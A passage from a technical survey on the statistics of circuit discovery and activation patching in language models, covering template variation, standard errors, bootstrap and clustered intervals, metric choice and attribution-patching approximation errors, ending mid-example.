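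Franco and colleagues found related patterns without patching. Their method, ACC++, uses a single run of the model to trace which earlier components cause each attention head to attend where it does. They applied it to indirect object prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders. The right answer comes first in "Mary and John … John gave" and second in "John and Mary … John gave". In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording. A researcher who balances a dataset on the feature that matters in one model could therefore miss the feature that matters in another.

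In GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9 copies the correct name whether it comes first or second, but receives different information in each case. Earlier heads mark the name as the second item in a pair when it comes second, but rely on more general cues about sentence structure when it comes first. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. If the head is equally important in both orders, its patching score will hardly vary between templates, even though the scores of the edges leading into it will vary.

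How well an average describes individual prompts also depends on component size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* took the top 10% of components for each prompt and measured what share of them were also in the top 10% for at least half of the task's prompts. The median was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% for individual neurons. Part of the agreement across prompts for heads and blocks comes from components that many tasks use, since the circuits of two different tasks still had an average Jaccard index of 0.56.

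### Sparse models

If models spread a task over several circuits because they have enough connections to do so, a model with fewer connections might have to use one circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues tested this on transformers that other researchers had trained on computer code with most of the weights set to zero. Such models tend to have smaller circuits. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the other depended on the difference between the Python keywords "else" and "elif".

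The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. These circuits overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits from different tasks, which overlapped about as much as circuits from different templates of the quotation task. The sparser models may therefore just be reusing the same few components for many purposes. Wu and colleagues found no strong evidence that sparsity merges the template circuits into one, and they leave open how much of the extra overlap comes from merging.

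### Different edges and different mechanisms

Circuits with different edges can still perform the same function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, edges found in only one frequency band's circuit improved accuracy on the other bands almost as much as on their own. According to the paper, Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one group of prompts works on another. But the paper's own experiments varied the words in the template slots, so they do not show that circuits from different templates are interchangeable.

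Rai and colleagues ran transfer tests on variants of the same task that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. For each pair, they extracted a circuit from each variant and checked whether it reproduced the model's behaviour on the other. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. The 7 failures are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may only partly overlap.

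Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs with no transfer and 0.54 for pairs with transfer in both directions. Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap, which is much lower and makes a shared mechanism less likely, but a transfer test would be more direct evidence.

Good performance on a mixed dataset does not show a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of arithmetic prompts and prompts that ask which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found using only the arithmetic prompts scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on the box task, where 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour. The circuit found using the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task. It shared 15% of its edges with only the arithmetic circuit and 55% with only the box circuit, so it was largely two circuits joined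 together.

### One average or several

Researchers disagree about what to do with this variation. Wu and colleagues argue that averaging over templates to find a single circuit for a task is a mistake. They suggest defining a task as the set of samples that engage the same circuit. Rai and colleagues similarly propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before averaging, and Franco and colleagues choose one representative circuit for each cluster.

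Separate results for each template are better for explaining how a model reaches an answer, since an average over two mechanisms may describe neither. They are also safer for planning an intervention, because they can reveal a component that helps on one template and hurts on another.

But if a task is defined by its circuit, the number of tasks depends on a threshold. Sun grouped the 64 kinds of addition by the rank correlation between their edge scores. A threshold of 0.4 gave one family, 0.6 gave roughly five, and as the threshold approached 1, each kind of addition became its own family. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a principled way to decide which templates share a circuit.

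Grouping prompts by their scores also makes each group look more uniform than it is, because some prompts have similar scores only by chance. Rai and colleagues compared their clusters with random groups. The clusters were most informative for the seven pairs of variants that did not transfer at all, but for the other pairs they were not consistently more structured than the random groups. Reporting results by template avoids this problem if the researcher chooses the templates before seeing any scores.

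The alternative is to keep the average as the target. Under Sun's definition, the average exists whether the model uses one mechanism or many, and differences between templates do not bias it. It is the right quantity for predicting the mean effect of patching a component over a known mix of inputs, or for comparing components on a shared benchmark. However, researchers have to justify the mix they choose. Weighting every template equally is convenient but rarely matches how often each kind of sentence occurs in ordinary text.

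If a paper publishes the mean score for each template alongside the overall average, readers can reweight the scores to match the inputs they expect. For example, suppose a component scores 1.0 in template A and 0 in template B. A reader who expects 90% of inputs to resemble A and the rest to resemble B can compute a score of 0.9 without rerunning the experiment.

Wu and colleagues also draw a more pessimistic conclusion about finding a comprehensive circuit for a task that can appear in countless templates. They call it impossible in a conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, but write in the abstract of the full paper that it may be challenging. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because a task with countless templates may not have countless circuits. Their appendix lists 30 templates for subject-verb agreement, but the circuits in GPT-2 small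 fell into only two clearly separate groups.

### Fixed templates and new templates

Whether differences between templates count as sampling error depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. If the claim covers only templates A and B in equal shares, the difference between them is part of what the average measures. Stratified sampling, which fixes the number of prompts from each template in advance, then leaves only the variation between prompts within a template as sampling error. With 50 prompts from each template, the component that scores 1.0 on A and 0 on B has an average of exactly 0.5 and a standard error of zero. If the generator instead picks a template at random for each of 100 prompts, the shares vary by chance and the standard error is 0.05.

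If the claim is about new templates, A and B are a sample of two. Their means differ by 1.0, so the standard error of their average is 0.5, no matter how many prompts each template supplies. With 15 templates whose means have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would still be about 0.13. As with repeated corruptions of one clean input, the calculation has to treat the prompts from each template as a cluster, not as independent samples.

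The same distinction applies to the words in the slots. The error estimate for a claim about names in general has to include the variation between names.

These calculations assume that the templates are random draws from some larger set, which is seldom true. Researchers write templates by hand, and they are often similar. All 14 of the indirect object templates that Wu and colleagues list begin with "Then", "After" or "When", and all their subject-verb templates begin with "The". Even a correct standard error applies only to templates that the same person might have written.

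Testing a circuit on a different kind of template is more informative. Rai and colleagues found a circuit using prompts that asked about the first object in a list, and it scored 0.93 on those prompts. It scored 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth object, although a person would call both the same task.

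## Estimating the average score and its standard error

Once a researcher has chosen the pairs and decided which population they represent, estimating the average takes a few lines of arithmetic. Errors usually come from treating related pairs as independent, or from using a metric or summary that does not suit the scores.

### A worked example with eight pairs

Suppose that patching one head on eight independent pairs lowers the logit difference by 1.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 0.7, 1.1, 0.3 and 1.0.

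1. Average the scores. They add up to 7.2, so the mean is 0.90.
2. Subtract the mean from each score, square the results and add them up, which gives 1.28. Divide by 7, one fewer than the number of pairs, because the mean came from the same scores. The square root is the spread, 0.43.
3. Divide the spread by √8. The standard error is 0.15.
4. Multiply the standard error by 2.36, the value that the t distribution gives for eight observations and 95% confidence. The margin is 0.36, and the 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 1.26.

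With $s$ for the spread and $t_{n-1}$ for the multiplier, the interval is

$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the researcher repeated the experiment with new sets of eight pairs, about 95% of such intervals would contain the population score. The interval does not show the range of scores for individual sentences, and three of the eight scores lie outside it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same standard error for benchmark scores but multiplies it by 1.96, the value for large samples. With eight pairs, this gives a narrower interval, from 0.60 to 1.20. If the scores follow a normal distribution, such intervals contain the population score only about 91% of the time. With 100 pairs, the t multiplier is 1.98, so the choice hardly matters. Miller also suggests reporting the standard error in parentheses beside the mean, along with the number of questions.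 For the head above, that is 0.90 (0.15) from 8 pairs.

### How many pairs to run

To find the number of pairs for a given margin $d$, solve the large-sample formula for $n$:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\, s}{d}\right)^2$$

For a margin of 0.05, the example needs (1.96 × 0.428 / 0.05)² ≈ 281 pairs. This figure is rough because it uses a standard deviation estimated from only eight scores. If the scores are normal, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.28 to 0.87, which corresponds to about 120 to 1,160 pairs. Recalculating after the first hundred pairs is safer than relying on a pilot of eight.

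Fewer pairs are enough when the whole population is a short list of pairs. Drawing $n$ of $N$ pairs without repetition multiplies the usual standard error by √(1 − n/N). Kramár and colleagues built a small version of the indirect object task with 120 possible pairs. Measuring 60 of them would reduce the standard error to 71% of what the usual formula gives.

### How much exact scores vary

When Méloux and colleagues made exact measurements on GPT-2 small, an edge's coefficient of variation was often about 0.5. The eight invented scores have a coefficient of 0.48, so their relative spread is realistic.

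The paper is inconsistent about which task this result comes from. According to the main text, the compute needed for exact patching limited the experiment to indirect object identification, but the caption of the main figure names the greater-than task. An appendix describes a second figure as the same experiment on indirect objects instead of greater-than, and the limitations section lists both tasks. Most likely, the experiment covered both tasks and the main figure shows greater-than. The task matters because the metric was a difference in probabilities for greater-than and the logit difference for indirect objects. Changing the metric can change the coefficient of variation even if the component does the same thing.

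Data from Huang (2026), *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, suggest a similar amount of variation. Huang set heads of GPT-2 small to zero while the model copied a word from an earlier sequence. For five heads chosen on other prompts, the average effect on log-probability over 100 prompts was 0.412, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474. That implies a standard error of about 0.031, a standard deviation across prompts of about 0.31, and a coefficient of variation of about 0.75. Scores for a single head may vary more, because each prompt's score was an average over the five heads.

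Méloux and colleagues call the causal effect of a component volatile, which is fair for single pairs. If an edge's scores are normally distributed with a coefficient of variation of 0.5, about one pair in 44 has a score with the opposite sign to the mean. With a coefficient of 1, about one pair in six does. A researcher who patches a single pair can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

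It does not follow that the average is unreliable. Its standard error, as a share of the mean, is the coefficient of variation divided by √n:

| Coefficient of variation | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 32% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 30% | 9.5% |

Even when the standard deviation is as large as the mean, 1,000 independent pairs give a relative standard error of 3.2%. The same table applies to gradient approximations, whose scores usually have higher coefficients of variation, but their average can also be biased.

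Even when each edge's average score is precise, the ranking of edges may be uncertain. For example, if two edges have population scores of 1.00 and 0.95 and a coefficient of variation of 0.5, then with 100 pairs each average has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the gap between the scores. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so many of them will have scores this close to another edge's.

### The bootstrap

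The formula for the standard error applies to a mean. A median, a ratio or a rank may have no simple formula, and the bootstrap is a general substitute. The researcher treats the observed pairs as if they were the whole population, repeatedly draws samples from them, and checks how much the result changes from one sample to the next.

1. Compute the score of every component on every pair once, and store the scores.
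2. Draw $n$ pairs at random from the $n$ stored pairs, with replacement, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the average, or whatever summary is of interest, for this new sample.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times. Huang used 2,000 repetitions.
5. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. With 2,000 repetitions, that means dropping 50 values at each end. The values that remain span the 95% percentile interval.

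For the eight scores above, one draw might be 0.4, 1.2, 1.6, 0.4, 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.88. Over many draws, the percentile interval is roughly 0.62 to 1.18. Resampling doesn't require running the model again. The researcher should use the same draw of pairs for all components, because the components' scores tend to rise and fall together from pair to pair, and comparisons between them depend on this shared variation.

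Percentile intervals are too narrow when there are few pairs. The interval above is 23% narrower than the t-interval, partly because redrawing from eight scores slightly understates the spread and partly because the percentiles don't account for uncertainty in the spread. If the scores are normal, an interval of this width contains the population score about 89% of the time instead of 95%. With 100 pairs, the two intervals differ by less than 2%.

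Heavy tails are a more serious problem. Suppose a component scores 10 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, so its population score is 0.1. A sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of the high-scoring ones. Every redrawn average is then 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. So does the t-interval, because the observed spread is 0. No method based only on those 100 scores can detect a kind of prompt that is missing from the sample. When the sample contains one or two extreme scores, recomputing the mean without the largest shows how much the result depends on it.

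Huang reports, for example, that GPT-2 small answered none of 200 arithmetic questions correctly, with a bootstrap interval for its accuracy of 0.0% to 0.0%. An exact interval for 0 successes in 200 independent trials extends to about 1.8%.

The percentile method can also fail when the summary involves choosing a maximum. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) used 16 prompt pairs to find the direction that best separates a model's activations on contrasting prompts, and measured how strong the separation is along it. For one model the estimate was 8.37, which is above its 95% bootstrap interval of 3.64 to 7.95. The paper attributes this to the choice of direction, which fits the particular pairs available. The score of the highest-ranked head in a sweep is also a maximum, so a percentile interval for it needs similar caution.

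Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary mean over many questions, and recommends the formula unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points. This is compatible with Miller's advice, which assumes a large sample. The warning is also based on benchmarks that mark answers correct or incorrect, where a small sample can easily be all correct or all incorrect. Logit differences are continuous, and a t-interval is usually adequate for a sample of 30 or 50 without extreme values. For a median or a ratio, the bootstrap is more convenient.

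### Prompts that share a template

Every formula so far assumes independent pairs. Prompts from the same template tend to have similar scores, so each additional one contributes less new information. The within-template correlation, $\rho$, measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between templates. With $m$ prompts per template, the variance of the average grows by a factor that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes from Kish's work on survey sampling:

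$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\,(m - 1)$$

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With 10 templates, 100 prompts from each and a correlation of 0.2 between scores from the same template, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 99 = 20.8, so the 1,000 prompts carry as much information as 1,000 / 20.8 ≈ 48 independent ones. If the standard deviation of the scores is 0.43, the true standard error is about 0.062, while the usual formula gives 0.014.

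More templates help far more than more prompts per template. The table keeps the total at 1,000 prompts and the correlation at 0.2.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20.8 | 48 |
| 50 | 20 | 4.8 | 208 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

With only 10 templates, the effective sample size can never exceed 10 / 0.2 = 50, however many prompts the researcher generates from each.

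To compute the standard error from data, one can add up the deviations from the overall mean within each template before squaring them. This is the clustered standard error that Miller recommends for related questions. In its simplest form, with $S_{ic}$ for the score of prompt $i$ in template $c$, it is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (S_{ic} - \hat{\mu})\Big)^2}$$

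Suppose the eight scores came from four templates with two prompts each: (1.2, 1.6), (0.4, 0.3), (0.9, 1.0) and (0.7, 1.1). The deviations from the mean add up to 1.0, −1.1, 0.1 and 0 within the four templates. The squares of these sums add up to 2.22, so the clustered standard error is √2.22 / 8 ≈ 0.19, compared with 0.15 if all eight scores are treated as independent.

Even 0.19 is too low, because the formula underestimates the error when there are few clusters. The standard error calculated from the four template means (1.4, 0.35, 0.95 and 0.9) is 0.22. The t multiplier for four observations is 3.18, so the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 1.58. This is almost twice as wide as the interval calculated from the same scores by treating the eight pairs as independent.

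*GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for the clustered formula. It reports that tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time when there are 11 to 20 clusters. Many patching datasets have fewer than 20 templates, so averaging within each template and using a t-interval is better for them.

None of the published studies discussed here gives the within-template correlation of exact patching scores, but Miller's measurements on benchmarks suggest that the adjustment can be large. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test with fewer questions per passage, the ratio was only 1.10. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.88. Using the design effect formula, the MGSM ratio corresponds to a correlation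 of about 0.28.

The bootstrap needs the same adjustment. The researcher draws whole templates with replacement and keeps all the prompts of each template drawn. Drawing individual prompts would break up the clusters and give intervals that are too narrow. In a study of manipulated face photographs where each of 40 people appeared in several test pairs, *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) likewise resampled the people rather than the pairs.

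Some datasets have two overlapping sets of clusters. Kramár and colleagues tested how models choose between "a" and "an" by combining each of ten nouns that take "a" with each of ten that take "an". Each clean noun appears in ten of the 100 pairs, and so does each corrupted noun. For a claim about nouns in general, one can compute the squared standard error three times: clustering by clean noun, clustering by corrupted noun, and treating the pairs as independent. Adding the first two results and subtracting the third gives the squared standard error of the average. With ten nouns on each side, the estimate will be rough.

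Standard errors don't need to be clustered by template if the claim covers only the templates in the dataset, in fixed proportions. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that correlation within groups is not enough reason to cluster, and that the decision depends on how the data were sampled.

### Mean or median

The median of the eight scores is 0.95, close to the mean. If the score of 1.6 were 16, the mean would rise from 0.90 to 2.70 and its standard error from 0.15 to 1.90, but the median would stay at 0.95.

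For a large sample of normally distributed scores, the standard error of the median is about 1.25 times that of the mean, so the median needs about 57% more pairs for the same precision. When the scores have heavy tails, the median can have the smaller standard error.

The median also describes the score on a typical prompt rather than the average effect. A component that scores 1 on 40% of prompts and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.4 but a median of 0, so a researcher who ranks components by median will miss it. If the extreme scores are real effects and not bugs, a claim about the average effect has to include them.

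Méloux and colleagues compared circuits built from summed scores, which rank edges in the same order as the mean, with circuits built from medians. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the two circuits had the same 20 edges. On the same task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one circuit had seven edges and the other six, and they shared only two (a Jaccard index of 0.182). The scores were gradient approximations, so some of the disagreement may come from approximation error. The comparison still shows that researchers have to report which average they used.

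### Absolute values inside or outside the average

Researchers who care only about the size of an effect often take absolute values, either after averaging, which gives |E[S]|, or before averaging, which gives E[|S|].

Kramár and colleagues use both. They define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but their fast estimates average the absolute values, to prevent positive and negative effects from cancelling. They measure the amount of cancellation with the ratio

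$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i S_i\right|}{\sum_i |S_i|}$$

The ratio is 0 if all the scores have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Cancellation is reportedly frequent on the indirect object task.

Both versions overstate effects near zero, but more data reduces this bias only for the absolute value of the average. If a component's population score is 0, its estimated average is as likely to be above zero as below it, and taking the absolute value turns every error into an apparent effect. For a roughly normal estimate, the expected absolute value is then about 0.80 standard errors. The bias falls quickly as the population score moves away from zero, to 0.17 standard errors when the score equals one standard error and 0.02 when it equals two.

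Averaging the absolute values instead gives an expected value of 0.80 times the spread, which does not shrink as the sample grows. The table shows the expected values for a component with a population score of 0 and normally distributed scores with a spread of 0.43.

| Pairs | Absolute value of the average | Average of the absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.34 |
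| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.34 |

The value of 0.34 is correct for E[|S|], the average size of the change in the metric when this component is patched. It does not mean that the component contributes consistently to the behaviour. Reporting the signed mean alongside the average absolute value distinguishes a component that always helps from one that helps and hurts equally often.

### Averages of ratios

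In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda divide patching effects by the gap between the clean and the corrupted run. This makes tasks easier to compare, but the result depends on whether one divides before or after averaging.

Suppose that restoring a component raises the logit difference by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 on three pairs, where the clean and corrupted runs differ by 5.0, 4.0 and 0.1. The three ratios are 0.2, 0.2 and 3.0, and their average is 1.13, which would mean that this one component more than restores the behaviour. Dividing the total effect by the total difference gives 2.1 / 9.1 = 0.23. The third pair dominates the average of the ratios because its denominator is so small, yet it contains little information about the behaviour because the corruption barely changed the output.

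Averaging over more pairs may not help. If the difference in the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero, and such values are not vanishingly rare, the expected absolute value of the ratio is infinite. The average then does not converge, because an occasional new pair with a tiny denominator moves it again. Removing pairs whose difference is below a minimum solves this but, like any filter, changes the population.

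The ratio of averages is usually the better choice. For effects $a_i$, differences $b_i$ and overall ratio $R$, its approximate standard error is

$$SE(R) \approx \frac{\mathrm{sd}(a_i - R\, b_i)}{\bar{b}\,\sqrt{n}}$$

One can also bootstrap this ratio by redrawing pairs and recomputing both averages each time. Pairs with a larger difference between the runs have more weight in the ratio, so it describes the share of the total effect restored, not the share restored on a typical pair.

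### Choosing the metric

The metric affects the spread of the scores as well as their mean. In the table below, patching a head lowers the logit difference by exactly 1 on each of four prompts. The calculation assumes that the right and wrong names are the only possible answers, and it uses natural logarithms for log-probabilities.

| Logit difference on the clean run | Score in logit difference | Score in probability | Score in log-probability | Score in accuracy |
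|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −3 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2 |

The head does the same thing on every prompt, but three of the four metrics vary widely between prompts because the model's confidence before the patch differs. Coefficients of variation are therefore not comparable between studies that used different metrics.

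Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because a fixed contribution from one component changes it by about the same amount whatever the other components do. Each component adds a vector to a running total inside the model, and the logits are roughly a linear function of that total. By contrast, they estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

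Probability is also bounded between 0 and 1, which can hide components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiments on GPT-2 small, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted sentences, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. One head known to favour the wrong name had an effect of −0.022, just short of the detection threshold of −0.027, but they detected it when they used the logit difference instead. When they replaced all the names with random ones, the probability of the right name fell to 0.0005, and using probability they could detect neither of the two known harmful heads.

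Noising has a similar problem at the upper limit. If the right name already has a probability of 0.97, removing a harmful head can raise it by at most 0.03.

Zhang and Nanda also found that, on factual prompts, the subject's last token looks more important when effects are measured in probability rather than logit difference. With token replacement, its total effect was 4.33 times that of the subject's middle tokens in probability but only 1.22 times in logit difference. With Gaussian noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so which position had the larger effect depended on the metric.

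Log-probability has no lower limit, so it remains sensitive when the model gives the right name a probability near 0. It saturates near a probability of 1, as the first row of the table shows. Averages of log-probability therefore give a lot of weight to prompts that the model gets wrong, and dropping those prompts can change the result considerably. A patch that changes the probability of every name also changes the log-probability of the right one, while the logit difference cancels any contribution common to both names.

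Accuracy is the least sensitive of the four metrics because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. On Huang's arithmetic task, GPT-2 small had an accuracy of 0.0%, which no ablation could lower. On Huang's copying task, its accuracy was 99.5% (199 of 200 prompts), but an ablation could do considerable damage without changing the top answer. The average log-probability of the right answer had room to rise or fall on both tasks. It was −7.44 on arithmetic, a probability of about 1 in 1,700, and −0.83 on copying, a probability of about 0.44.

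Setting one of the five selected heads to zero lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average on the copying task, which cuts its probability by about a third. In Huang's comparison of the tasks, doing the same on arithmetic lowered the log-probability by about 0.27, although accuracy there was already zero and could not fall.

Accuracy also takes many pairs to estimate. If a patch turns 2% of right answers into wrong ones and has no other effect on accuracy, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the coefficient of variation is 7. A relative standard error of 10% then requires 4,900 independent pairs, compared with 25 for a logit difference with a coefficient of variation of 0.5. Accuracy is still a reasonable final check on a complete circuit, where the question is whether the model gets the answer right.

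For any of these metrics, reading the probabilities directly from the model is better than sampling an answer and marking it right or wrong. Sampling adds variance that has nothing to do with the component. In one of Miller's examples, where the probability of a right answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, using the probabilities cuts the variance of the average by two thirds.

The logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell. In denoising, the corrupted run often gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that only damages the model can look like a restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately. Kramár and colleagues point out that the choice of wrong answer may be arbitrary when several continuations are plausible, and they use the negative log-probability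 of the right answer instead.

Computing several metrics takes almost no extra compute, since they all come from the same runs. If the metrics agree, the conclusion does not depend on which one is used. If they disagree, a researcher who picks the metric with the narrowest interval after seeing the results will understate the error, because that interval does not account for the selection. Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the main metric before patching.

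## Errors added by gradient approximations

Exact patching takes a lot of compute when components are small and numerous. Under Méloux and colleagues' formula, exact edge scores take two forward passes per edge per pair. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 100 pairs need 2 × 32,491 × 100, or about 6.5 million passes. Storing the clean metric and the corrupted activations once per pair can roughly halve that, to about 3.2 million. Gradient methods need the same number of runs per pair however many components there are, but they add approximation error to every score.

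Exact patching is still practical for larger components. With the same storage, scoring all 144 attention heads takes 146 forward passes per pair, or 14,600 for 100 pairs. Some of the gradient methods below require more compute than that.

### One gradient for all components

Attribution patching assumes that the metric changes in a straight line as a component's activation changes. Let $a$ be the component's clean activation and $a'$ its corrupted activation. Let $f$ be the metric as a function of that activation, with the model reading the clean input. The patching score is then $S = f(a) - f(a')$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

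$$f(a') \approx f(a) + (a' - a) \cdot \nabla f(a)$$

and substituting this into the score gives the estimate

$$\hat{S} = (a - a') \cdot \nabla f(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(a)$ lists how fast the metric changes with each number in the activation. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) on the clean input and (0.5, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1). The estimated patching effect is 1.5 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.1 = 0.65. If exact patching gives 0.6, the approximation error on this pair is 0.05.

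Attribution patching is fast because one backward pass computes the gradient for every activation in the model. Each pair of prompts needs a clean forward pass, a corrupted forward pass and one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimated that the method is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for GPT-2 XL on a prompt of 100 tokens. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes the equivalent of four.

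Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections. It multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient of the metric with respect to the later component's input. The number of passes stays the same.

For a smooth function, the main part of the error is the next term of the expansion:

$$\hat{S} - S \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a' - a)^{\top} H\,(a' - a)$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the metric. Halving the size of the change halves the estimated score but cuts the error to a quarter, so the method works best for components whose activations change little.

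In Nanda's experiments on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the gradient approximation was good for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but bad for the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. The model rescales this total before each layer uses it, so whether a change is small enough to approximate well depends on its size relative to the total. The approximation was also bad for the first MLP layer. Nanda suggests that this layer works as an extension of the token embeddings, which have no meaningful values halfway between two words.

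Some errors come from heads that compensate for each other. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when a Name Mover head fails, so fully patching a Name Mover head may change the output very little. The gradient measures only the effect of a small initial change, so it can give that head a large score. This score is wrong as an estimate of the patching score, but Nanda considers it useful for exploration because it flags a redundant head that exact patching would miss.

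### Error that more pairs do not remove

Like an exact score, a gradient estimate involves no chance once the pair is fixed. Its error is the same every time, but it differs between pairs. Write the estimate for pair $i$ as $\hat{S}_i = S_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the approximation error. The bias $b$ is the mean of this error over the population. For $n$ independent pairs, the mean squared error of the average is

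$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{S})}{n}$$

Only the second term shrinks as the dataset grows. If errors of +0.3 and −0.3 are equally common, they cancel in the average, so the bias is zero. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that the errors do not cancel on GPT-2.

Suppose the exact scores and the estimates both have a spread of 0.43, and the estimates have a bias of 0.1. The last column gives the typical error of exact patching on the same number of pairs.

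| Pairs | Squared bias | Variance of the average | Typical error, gradient | Typical error, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0185 | 0.169 | 0.136 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0018 | 0.109 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.101 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.100 | 0.004 |

Exact patching on 19 pairs has a typical error of 0.099, which is lower than attribution patching can reach with any number of pairs. But patching every edge of GPT-2 small on 19 pairs would take more than 600,000 forward passes. Nanda therefore recommends using the gradient to find promising components and then patching those exactly.

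This check removes false positives, the components whose estimates are too high, but it cannot recover false negatives, the important components whose estimates are so low that nobody checks them. Kramár and colleagues therefore focused on false negatives in their 2024 paper. They found two common causes and combined a correction for each into a method called AtP*.

### Saturated attention

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can read. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If nearly all the weight is already on one token, a small change in a query or key barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the whole query or key can still shift the weight to other tokens.

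When only one key changes, the attention weight on its token is a sigmoid function of its attention score, measured relative to the other tokens so that a score of 0 gives a weight of 0.5. If the attention score is 6 on the clean input and −2 after the patch, the weight falls by 0.88, from 0.998 to 0.119. The slope of the sigmoid at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. If each unit of attention to this token adds 2 to the logit difference, the key's true patching score is 1.76 and the estimate is 0.04.

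A gradient approximation can also overestimate a change. If the score starts at 0 and falls to −8, the weight drops from 0.5 to almost 0. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimated drop is 8 × 0.25 = 2, although a weight can never change by more than 1. Computing the change exactly would reveal the overestimate.

Kramár and colleagues correct both kinds of error by recomputing the softmax. They calculate the attention weights the head would have with the corrupted query or key, then multiply the true change in the weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to those weights. In the first example, this gives 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. The correction still uses a linear approximation for everything after the attention weights, so it isn't exact in general.

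For queries, the correction takes about as much compute as the attention part of one forward pass. Recomputing the attention weights separately for every key would take far more, growing with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square of the length by using the fact that when one key changes, the weights on all other tokens keep their proportions to each other. The full correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

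### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose a head has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so its patching score is 0.10. If the gradient approximation is exact for the direct effect but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated score is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the actual score.

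The correction, GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation by removing one layer at a time from the gradient calculation. For each of the model's $L$ layers, it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero and computes a new estimate $\hat{S}_\ell$ for every component. It then combines the absolute values:

$$\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat{S}_\ell|$$

Suppose the head is in layer 3 of a 12-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 8.

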